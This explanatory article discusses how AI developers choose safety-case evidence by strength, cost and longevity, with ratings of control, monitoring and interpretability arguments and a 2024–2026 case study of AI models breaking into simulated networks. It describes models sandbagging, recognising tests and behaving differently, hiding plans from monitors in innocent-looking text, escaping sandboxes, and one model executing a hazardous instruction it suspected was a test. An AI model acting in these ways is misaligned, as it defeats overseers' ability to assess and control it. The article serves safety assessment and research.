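# Choosing which safety evidence to build first for frontier AI models: strength, cost and how long it lasts

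## Safety cases and three measures of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works have written safety cases for decades, and regulators in those industries must approve the case before granting a licence. The practice spread to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a research programme on them.

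A developer preparing to release a model doesn't have enough staff, computing power and time to build every kind of safety evidence at once. Three measures help it choose what to build first. Strength is how much a result should change a reasonable estimate of the risk. Cost is the money, staff, computing power and delay involved in building the evidence and keeping it current. Longevity is how long the evidence keeps its strength, or up to what level of model capability.

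### Origins and contents of a safety case

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In much of the energy, petrochemical and transport sectors, safety used to mean following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. From the 1970s, a "structured safety case" had to include an argument for why the design and the tests together made the system safe. By the 1990s, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers were laying out that argument as a tree, with a main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the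 bottom. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners consider them effective.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case for an AI model that shows what a safety case has to contain. The claim is that the model stays below a threshold of unacceptable risk, which they set at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence includes test reports, a report from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to find ways a system or safeguard can fail) and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The scope is a deployment in which anyone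 with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.

The sample case also has an expiry condition. It allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act) and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case. The period of validity can therefore end early if capabilities improve faster than forecast. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this period a "deployment window" and compares extending it to renewing a nuclear licence. Safety engineers prefer a case that covers a system from design to decommissioning.

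Safety cases fit AI awkwardly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers devised them for deterministic systems built to a specification. A language model learns its behaviour from data, so its developer has to investigate to find out much of what a reactor engineer could look up.

### Five kinds of evidence and four kinds of argument

The investigation can produce several kinds of evidence.

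| Kind of evidence | What it shows | A plain example | Argument it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the skills needed to cause a given harm | Even after training on human demonstrations, the model cannot find the flaws in a login system | Inability |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it | A red team plays the part of a hostile model and fails to get sabotaged code past review | Control |
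| Security | The model stays in its permitted environment and nobody can steal its weights, the numbers that make it up | Hired hackers fail to copy the weights, and the model fails to get out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment | Control |
| Monitoring | Someone would notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it | Engineers plant fake sabotage in an agent's logs and the monitor flags it before the change goes live | Control |
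| Interpretability | Something about the model that its internal activity reveals and its outputs may not | Researchers find an internal pattern that accompanies lying and check for it during ordinary work | Trustworthiness |

The four argument types come from Clymer and colleagues, who illustrate them with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk (inability), a prisoner in jail (control), or a person who does not steal (trustworthiness). The owner may also trust an expert, the head of the security service, who says the diamond is safe (deference). In the AI version of deference, the expert is another AI system whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of the humans who would otherwise decide.

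No row of the table leads to deference, because an AI adviser deserves belief only after someone has argued that it is trustworthy. Deference therefore relies on the evidence for that argument. Trustworthiness arguments draw on interpretability and also on alignment assessments, in which developers investigate whether a model has goals or tendencies it was not meant to have. Much of this work consists of watching the model's behaviour. The rows can also overlap. For example, a monitor that reads a model's internal activity produces both monitoring evidence and interpretability evidence.

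Clymer and colleagues, who also rated sixteen specific arguments, expected developers to move through the types in order as models grew stronger, starting with inability. Developers can start there because a model too weak to do harm does not need to be contained, but they have to move on because useful models do not stay that weak.

### Strength

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. For a safety test, this means asking whether dangerous models would pass as well as whether safe ones would. The likelihood ratio measures how well a result discriminates by dividing the probability of the result if the system is safe by the probability of the same result if it is dangerous. A result with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. The idea goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good called the logarithm of the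 ratio the "weight of evidence", and the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

The ratio acts on the odds:

odds of safety after the result = odds of safety before × likelihood ratio

These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, so before any testing the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1. A test passes 90% of the safe models. One version of it catches 80% of the dangerous models, and another catches 40%.

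| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% | 60 ÷ 870 = 6.9% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 40 ÷ 130 = 31% |

A pass on the better test cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was, while a pass on the worse test leaves most of it.

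The two columns can describe the same test at two dates. The questions, the pass mark and the entry in the developer's report stay the same, but by the later date a pass has lost most of its value as evidence because dangerous models have become better at passing. One possible cause is new scaffolding that lets a model do in real use what it could not do in the test. Testers may also fall behind outsiders at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. A capable model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

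High standards require strong evidence. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. For a single pass to lower the chance from 10% to 0.1%, with the same 90% pass rate for safe models, the test would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous ones.

Nobody has measured such rates for frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on the weight of evidence in most cases, and recommend rough grades such as low, medium and high. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also uses words, grading each piece of evidence from "strong confirmation" down to "disconfirmation" according to whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewers judged the probabilities too subjective, and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another, for a figure to mean much.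 The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the share of dangerous models that would pass is the unknown that matters most.

### Cost per month of validity

A price tag means little without an expiry date. A fairer figure is

cost per month = building cost ÷ months of validity + monthly running cost

In two more invented examples, a capability test costs $300,000 to build and $10,000 a month to run, and newer models and better scaffolding make it obsolete after three months. A safeguard costs $1.2 million to build and $40,000 a month to run, and it lasts two years. Averaged over their lifetimes, the test costs $110,000 a month and the safeguard costs $90,000, although the safeguard costs four times as much to build.

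That result depends heavily on the safeguard lasting two years. If a more capable model defeats it after twelve months, its cost rises to $140,000 a month. It breaks even if it lasts about seventeen months. Developers can estimate what a safeguard will cost to build much better than how long it will last, so any argument for an expensive, durable safeguard should include a reason to expect it to last. Cost per month also leaves out how long the safeguard takes to build. A developer who has to decide about a release in six weeks may buy the test anyway, since the safeguard will not be ready.

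The total should also include reviewers' time. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which is roughly four person-months for one round of comments. Evidence that is good for three months would expire on the day such a review ended. If a developer rebuilt its evidence every quarter and had each version reviewed at that rate, it would need 32 person-months of reviewers' time over two years, compared with four for a safeguard that needed only one review.

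Cost per month says nothing about strength, and a cheap, durable result with a likelihood ratio near 1 is no bargain.

### Results that share a weakness

Passing several different tests is usually weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the tests usually don't fail independently. If they did, their ratios would multiply. One pass cuts the risk from 10% to 2.4%. A second would bring the combined ratio to 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, and cut the risk to 0.5%. A third would cut it to 0.1%.

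In a variation of the invented example, 10 of the 100 dangerous models can recognise any test and behave well until it is over. Each test still catches 80 of the 100, but all 80 come from the other 90. After two tests, about 11 dangerous models and 729 safe ones remain, so the risk is 1.5%. It is still 1.5% after a third test, because almost every dangerous model left can recognise tests, and more tests of the same kind will not remove those models. A developer who multiplied the three ratios would report a risk about twelve times too low.

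Dung and Mai (2025) compare two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection. Real cases lie between these extremes, and the range can be wide. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) calculate that two independent lines of argument, each worth 49% confidence, give 74% together. Without the assumption of independence, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

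Models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they are getting better at it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

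Whether models act on the suspicion that they are being tested is much less settled. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. This correlation may arise because models grow suspicious in the episodes where the danger is most obvious. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode the model remarked that it was probably in a test whose right answer was to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Even so, according to *Evaluation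 Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the results to be reliable.

A developer who cannot rule out that two behavioural tests fail on the same models cannot justify multiplying their ratios. Evidence with a different weakness adds more than a second behavioural test, even if it is weaker on its own. For example, a red team that plays the part of the hostile model does not depend on the real model behaving honestly. Interpretability can also partly avoid the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users.

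Adding a second, different line of argument can reduce doubt about a safety claim, but by less than one might hope. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a simplified model of a software safety claim and found that a second line cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found cases in which adding an entirely favourable second line left less confidence than the first line alone, though they took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

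### Evidence that other evidence depends on

Some evidence has value only when other evidence is already in place. Using the three measures to score each kind of evidence, dividing by cost and starting at the top of the list can therefore go badly wrong.

Security is the clearest case. Clymer and colleagues list secured weights as a prerequisite of every control argument. A monitor covers the copies of a model that run on the developer's servers, but a thief with the weights can run another copy without a monitor. Inability arguments can need security too. A developer may accept a narrow safety margin because it plans to withdraw the model if better scaffolding makes it dangerous, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights have leaked.

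Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat conditions like this as multipliers. In an invented example, a developer is 95% confident that its monitoring would prevent serious harm if the weights are secure, and 60% confident that they are secure. Multiplying the two gives 57% confidence in the monitoring argument. Raising confidence in the monitoring to 99% increases the result to 59%, while raising confidence in security to 90% instead increases it to about 86%. Yet security would score close to zero if each piece of evidence were rated separately, because a secure server is hardly any evidence that the model on it will behave safely.

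Other preconditions are easier to miss. A capability test is only as good as the elicitation behind it. A red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence of safety only if the team was skilled and had good reason to try, and AISI makes the same point about all negative evidence of this kind. Claims that two lines of argument are independent also need support. Bloomfield and Rushby combine two lines that give 95% and 90% confidence into 99.5%, then multiply by their 90% confidence that the two are different enough, which gives 89.5%, lower than the stronger line alone.

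When a safety case depends on many conditions all holding, each one needs very high confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks in which every part had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. They propose that developers rank their doubts instead of their evidence. A doubt ranks higher if it would do great damage to the argument, is likely to prove justified and would take little effort to resolve.

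## A 2024 rating of sixteen safety arguments

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen safety arguments on three scales that roughly correspond to cost, strength and longevity. Practicality is how close an argument is to being usable, maximum strength is how much confidence it could give, and scalability is how capable AI systems can become before it stops working. The four researchers chose a varied selection from the arguments they thought did best on these scales, which partly explains why so many of the ratings are high.

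### What the labels mean

| Label | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Needs research breakthroughs of a kind the field has not seen before | Gives only supplementary evidence, so stronger arguments must bring the risk down to an acceptable level | Falls short of the moderate standard |
| Moderate | Needs research advances, but of a kind where incremental progress has occurred and will probably continue | Can bring the risk down to an acceptable level together with other arguments of similar strength | Applies to AI systems that automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies |
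| Strong | Needs no fundamental advance, though a frontier AI company might need up to a year of implementation work | Could bring the risk down to an acceptable level without any other argument | Applies to AI systems that are collectively superhuman and produce work that humans cannot consistently and reliably evaluate |

An example of the highest level of scalability is a group of AI systems that produces thousands of pages of specialised research a day, more than the few qualified experts could check.

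The labels for maximum strength depend on the initial risk. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.1% and the risk before any evidence is 10%. The odds of safety must rise from 9 to 1 to 999 to 1, so a strong argument needs a likelihood ratio of 111. Two independent arguments with ratios of about 10.5 each would also be enough together, and each would count as moderate. If the initial risk is 1%, a ratio of about 10 is enough, so either argument would count as strong.

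Practicality describes a version of the argument that a developer could make soon, while maximum strength describes the best version anyone might ever make. For monitoring, Clymer and colleagues wrote that a "moderately strong" argument needed no research advances, but they labeled monitoring's maximum strength as strong. A strong label for both practicality and maximum strength therefore doesn't mean that a developer could have a strong argument within a year.

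### Capability tests

Capability tests got the highest label for maximum strength and the lowest for scalability. Testing directly whether a model can help build a bioweapon would be dangerous, so a red team lists the ways a model or its users could cause a catastrophe and designs a harmless "proxy task" for each. A model that fails the task should be unable to carry out the real plan. If the threat is a terrorist asking a chatbot for instructions, the proxy task might be to score above 50% on questions about developing bioweapons. If it is a model supporting itself on the internet while it gathers money, the task might be to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The testers also train the model on human demonstrations of the task, in case ordinary prompting has missed an ability.

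This argument is rated strong because its safety margin can be wide. Testers can estimate the margin by giving the model easier versions of a dangerous task. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was so far from being able to cause a catastrophe that testers could have made many mistakes and still reached the right conclusion. They have little room for error when a model is close to being able to do the dangerous task, because better scaffolding could make it capable enough.

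Scalability is weak because AI systems gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A system that could do half of a large economy's cognitive work could probably also earn enough online to keep copies of itself running, which is one of the outcomes the tests are meant to rule out. Better tests would detect the danger more reliably, but the claim that the model is incapable of harm would still be false.

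The practicality label is "strong" in the summary beside the argument but "moderate - strong" in the explanation below it. Developers could already build and run the tests in 2024, but researchers had a limited understanding of when training on demonstrations brings out everything a model can do. There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may be able to do the task only in a way they don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. The lower label seems better, because every negative result depends on the elicitation having worked.

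### Safeguards, written reasoning and model internals

Control arguments assume that some models and users will follow their best available plan for causing a catastrophe. A red team tries to find those plans and carry them out against the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues rated control in general as moderate to strong for practicality and scalability, and strong for maximum strength. They also rated particular safeguards, and rated two of the methods again as support for trustworthiness. Where the summary label and the explanation differ, the table gives both.

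| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Strong (explanation: moderate to strong) | Strong | Weak |
| Isolation | Strong | Strong | Weak (explanation: moderate) |
| Monitoring | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Externalised reasoning, for control | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Externalised reasoning, for trustworthiness | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
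| Interpretability, for control | Weak (explanation: weak to moderate) | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability, for trustworthiness | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Testbeds | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

An isolated model can affect the world only through a few channels. In an extreme version, only a handful of trusted developers can interact with it. The reason given for isolation's scalability rating is that most cognitive work requires contact with the world, so an isolated system could not automate half of it. This explanation fits "weak" better than "moderate". If it is right, developers can no longer rely on isolation once they want to use the model for more than a sealed environment allows, even if the model never gets out.

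Monitoring uses a second AI model to check the first model's inputs and outputs. The monitor can block a dangerous action before it happens, or the developer can let the first model act and shut it down once a bad action is detected. Shutting it down afterwards only works if the first bad action is not catastrophic. Monitoring scales poorly because a very capable model does work that humans cannot easily evaluate, which makes harmful work hard to recognise.

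Clymer and colleagues use the term "externalised reasoning" for arguments that rely on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. If a model cannot plan a task as difficult as copying its own weights to an outside server without writing the plan down, a monitor can read the plan and stop the model. They list three ways this could fail: the model might not need to write the plan down, it might hide the plan in innocent-looking text, or the plan might be too complicated for the monitor to recognise as dangerous. Developers can check for each by training a copy of the model to evade the monitor and seeing whether it succeeds.

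The same method scales less well as support for trustworthiness, where the developer looks for signs that a model is only pretending to behave well. Models in 2024 already seemed nearly able to work out, without writing anything, that they should hide an unwanted goal. They had more trouble telling a real opportunity to misbehave from a trap set by the developer, which can take several steps of logic. All of these ratings depend on the assumption that a model's hard thinking will continue to appear in readable text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would test that assumption in 2026.

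Interpretability has almost the opposite profile. In principle, it can examine everything a model computes, so it need not stop working at any level of capability. With the tools of 2024, researchers could find internal patterns that corresponded to particular concepts, but a developer who found no sign of a dangerous plan could not tell whether the plan was absent or the tools were too coarse to detect it. For trustworthiness, Clymer and colleagues lowered interpretability's maximum strength to moderate, explaining that the versions that might be usable in the near term would not be strong.

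Testbeds examine the developer's methods rather than the model it wants to release. In one example, evaluators train two models, one harmless and one that inserts malware into its code in a narrow set of situations. The developer sees the models only where they behave alike and has to work out from their internal activity which is which. Designing a testbed takes careful thought but no fundamental advance. Testbeds can also work in fields where people struggle to judge the answers. For instance, evaluators could train models to produce correct and incorrect research in string theory and ask the developer to tell them apart. Maximum strength is only moderate because a model trained to misbehave may be a poor guide to one that developed bad intentions by itself.

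### The three highest ratings

Clymer and colleagues ranked monitoring, externalised reasoning and testbeds highest overall. They gave none of the sixteen arguments full marks, and expected strong, highly scalable arguments to need further research.

The rating has no rule for combining the scales, and the top three arguments have only a small lead. If weak counts as 1, moderate as 2 and strong as 3, with half points in between, testbeds and externalised reasoning as a control argument each score 8 out of 9 on the summary labels. Monitoring scores 7.5, and capability tests and isolation score 7. These gaps are no larger than the discrepancies between the summary labels and the explanations. For example, amplification, which means speeding up or copying an AI system that developers already trust, is rated moderate for practicality in its summary but strong in its explanation. The higher label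 would raise its score from 7 to 8, level with testbeds.

The ratings don't cover the security of a model's weights, so a developer can't use them to decide how early to work on it. But Clymer and colleagues made weight security a prerequisite of both trustworthiness and control arguments, and suggested that outside auditors test it by trying to break in.

### The predicted order of reliance

After inability, Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference. Control can last longer than inability because the red team has private knowledge of the safeguards, can try one attack after another more easily than the model can, and can use AI assistance. A superhuman model might still find a way out that the red team had not considered. Developers would then have to argue that the model behaves well even when it could do harm.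 AI systems and their surroundings may eventually become too complex for humans to judge, and people would then have to rely on AI advisers.

Developers can combine these arguments, and a calculation in the paper shows how. Suppose a developer will withdraw all its AI systems as soon as it catches one serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. Then

risk = chance of at least one serious attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one

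If attempts are independent, the second factor is *s* ÷ (*s* + *c*), where *s* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that the developer catches it. In an invented example where the developer catches 95% of attempts, 1% succeed and 4% fail unnoticed, the second factor is 1 ÷ 96, or about 1%. A pure control argument assumes that an attempt will happen, so the total risk is also about 1%, ten times the 0.1% threshold. To reach the threshold through control alone, the developer would have to catch 999 attempts for every one that succeeds. Alternatively, if a trustworthiness argument showed that the chance of any attempt was only 10%, the estimated risk would fall to about 0.1%.

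Real attempts are not independent, because a model may learn about the safeguards from failed attempts that nobody noticed. Clymer and colleagues suggested accounting for this by giving the model practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

Capability testing remains useful when developers move on to control. The red team again designs proxy tasks and trains the model on demonstrations, this time to find out whether the model can get past the safeguards. The skills and tools of elicitation therefore last longer than any claim that a model is harmless. The open question of when training on demonstrations works also applies to control, which is why Clymer and colleagues gave control in general the same "moderate - strong" rating for practicality.

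Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues made a similar forecast. They expected early safety cases to rest on inability, because developers had already organised their safety policies around capability thresholds and had tests for them. They expected the main focus to shift once models crossed those thresholds. This concerned them because developers had no well-established methods for supporting the later arguments, from control, trustworthiness or deference, and would first depend on such methods when a mistake could do more damage. Buhl and colleagues also thought that behavioural evidence might become less useful as models learned to adjust their behaviour to pass tests, which would make evidence from a model's internals or training more important.

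Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues argued in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) that control would fail for the same reason as inability, because both depend on a model's capabilities staying below some level. For control, the red team has to attack at least as well as the model could, and that claim becomes difficult to justify once the model is comparable to a human expert. Clymer and colleagues had placed the difficulty later, at the level of superhuman work. The difference between the two estimates depends on how much the red team's advantages help. Private knowledge of a safeguard and many tries at breaking it might let a team of ordinary experts stand in for a somewhat stronger attacker, but nobody knows how much stronger.

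If the earlier estimate is right, control arguments could stop working before trustworthiness arguments are ready to replace them. Dassanayake and colleagues judged the existing evidence for trustworthiness insufficient for highly capable models. They thought it could support inability and control arguments somewhat, but the safety case would still have to depend mainly on those arguments.

The agreement among these three papers supports the prediction less than it seems to, because the two later papers took their argument types from Clymer and colleagues and so were not independent forecasts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) gives a worked example that does at least fit the first step. It takes a Google DeepMind safety case that relied on inability and reworks it to rely heavily on control and other safeguards. Many doubts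 that would defeat an inability argument alone weaken the new version less. The paper rates one of these doubts, that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, as high for the inability branch and inapplicable to the control branches. It also describes the case for removing the inability branch as strong.

### Practicality without costs and scalability without dates

A rating of "strong" for practicality means a company could have a usable argument within about a year. The rating doesn't account for the staff, computing power or ongoing costs involved. Monitoring and capability testing are both rated strong, although a monitor uses computing power whenever the model runs and a test uses it only during testing. The rating also doesn't distinguish a three-week job from an eleven-month one, and that difference could decide what a developer builds before a release.

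Scalability has a similar gap. The scale measures AI capability rather than time, so a developer who wants to know how many months an argument will last has to forecast how fast AI will progress. The lowest label, "weak", also covers a wide range. It applies both to an argument that would fail on next month's model and to one that would hold until AI could do almost half of a large economy's cognitive work. The weak label for capability tests was therefore consistent with a useful life of weeks or years.

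An argument can also lose much of its value without its scalability label changing, because it needs to keep only moderate strength at a given level to count as scalable to that level. For example, an argument that starts out strong enough to stand alone could weaken until it needs support from others.

The ratings are estimates. Clymer and colleagues explained their reasons but did not base the labels on a survey or measurements, and they acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how strong the arguments were. Because there are only three labels, small differences of opinion can change the ranking.

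AISI researchers later built on the framework to produce a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control safety case. Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to the framework. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and that test flights are only one part of the case. Clymer and colleagues focused on what a developer can show when deciding whether to deploy a model, so their framework gives little credit to earlier decisions, such as changing the training to limit dangerous abilities.

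The objection applies less to unlearning, one of the control arguments. A developer can filter dangerous facts out of the training data or try to erase them after training, then keep checking whether the model has relearned them. Clymer and colleagues rated unlearning's maximum strength no higher than moderate, because many harmful plans, such as persuading a person to help, need no special knowledge. They rated its scalability strong, because some plans require particular facts however capable the model is.

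## Capability tests for cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 rating of capability tests as strong but short-lived evidence gave no dates for when that evidence would expire, but tests of hacking skill now provide some. In November 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Less than two years later, OpenAI could no longer make that argument for its newest model. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built.

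### The argument in the 2024 template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argued from inability, the claim that the model would not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a model would not do something.

The developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer can concentrate on the risk models that demand the least skill, because an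 AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. The pass mark is based on how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. These baselines are unreliable because volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals. A developer with a release date to meet also has a reason to pick tasks that its model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check its selection.

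How much elicitation the tests need depends on the attacker. At the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools and scaffolding, train it on examples of the task and continue until further work brings little improvement. Less effort may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but even the best effort may fall short if the attacker is a state, which may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues also covered sandbagging, but thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

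Their answer to imperfect elicitation is a safety margin, created by "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" that leave room for some improvement after release.

The tests cover only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, the developer has to monitor how people use the model after release and have plans for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. The inability argument therefore depended partly on monitoring evidence. Goemans and colleagues pointed out that harm might come too fast for the developer to respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The argument dealt mainly with help for human attackers. Attacks that an AI system carries out by itself still seemed speculative, and the paper left them to later research.

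### AISI's simulated networks

By early 2026, AISI was testing models on whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to work through a long series of steps without human help. AISI said the early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

A model that fails on such a weakly defended range is unlikely to break into a well-defended network, so failure is strong evidence of inability. Success is weaker evidence of danger, because real networks may have defences that the range lacks.

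AISI published results for seven models on two cyber ranges in February or March 2026. No model had yet completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, became the first to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges.

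AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. To succeed, a model had to obtain an administrator's credential from the research network. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints.

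AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
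| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. That is the right condition for an inability claim, but the results therefore do not show what the public could do with the released versions.

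Other conditions made the task easier than AISI intended or than a real attack might be. A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, but no login credentials. No person or AI system was watching the network and responding to the attack. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

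Because of these conditions, the tests left open whether either Astra model could get into such a network from outside or evade a security team. An inability argument requires the developer to show that the models couldn't. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved them.

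GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A model that fails on Zero Energy might still break into those real networks. Each time models beat an easy range and testers replace it with a harder one, a failure on the new range rules out less. Goemans and colleagues had told developers to test the easiest route to serious harm first. By that principle, the inability argument was already doubtful in April, when Mythos Preview got through the weakly defended network.

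### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own assessment three months before AISI published its results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

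A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's first High rating for cybersecurity, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. In August, it wrote of the unreleased Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*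 (2026). It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November.

The inability argument failed in August rather than September. It fails once a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even if nobody has yet shown that the model has it.

AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of the definition better than the first, because Zero Energy was a hardened target and the models started with only a goal. A test on one simulated network cannot show that a model could find flaws in many real critical systems.

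### How long each result lasted

These dates give a rough measure of longevity.

| "Cannot do this" result | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI model had reached High for cybersecurity | November 2024 or earlier | 5 February 2026 | At least 15 months |
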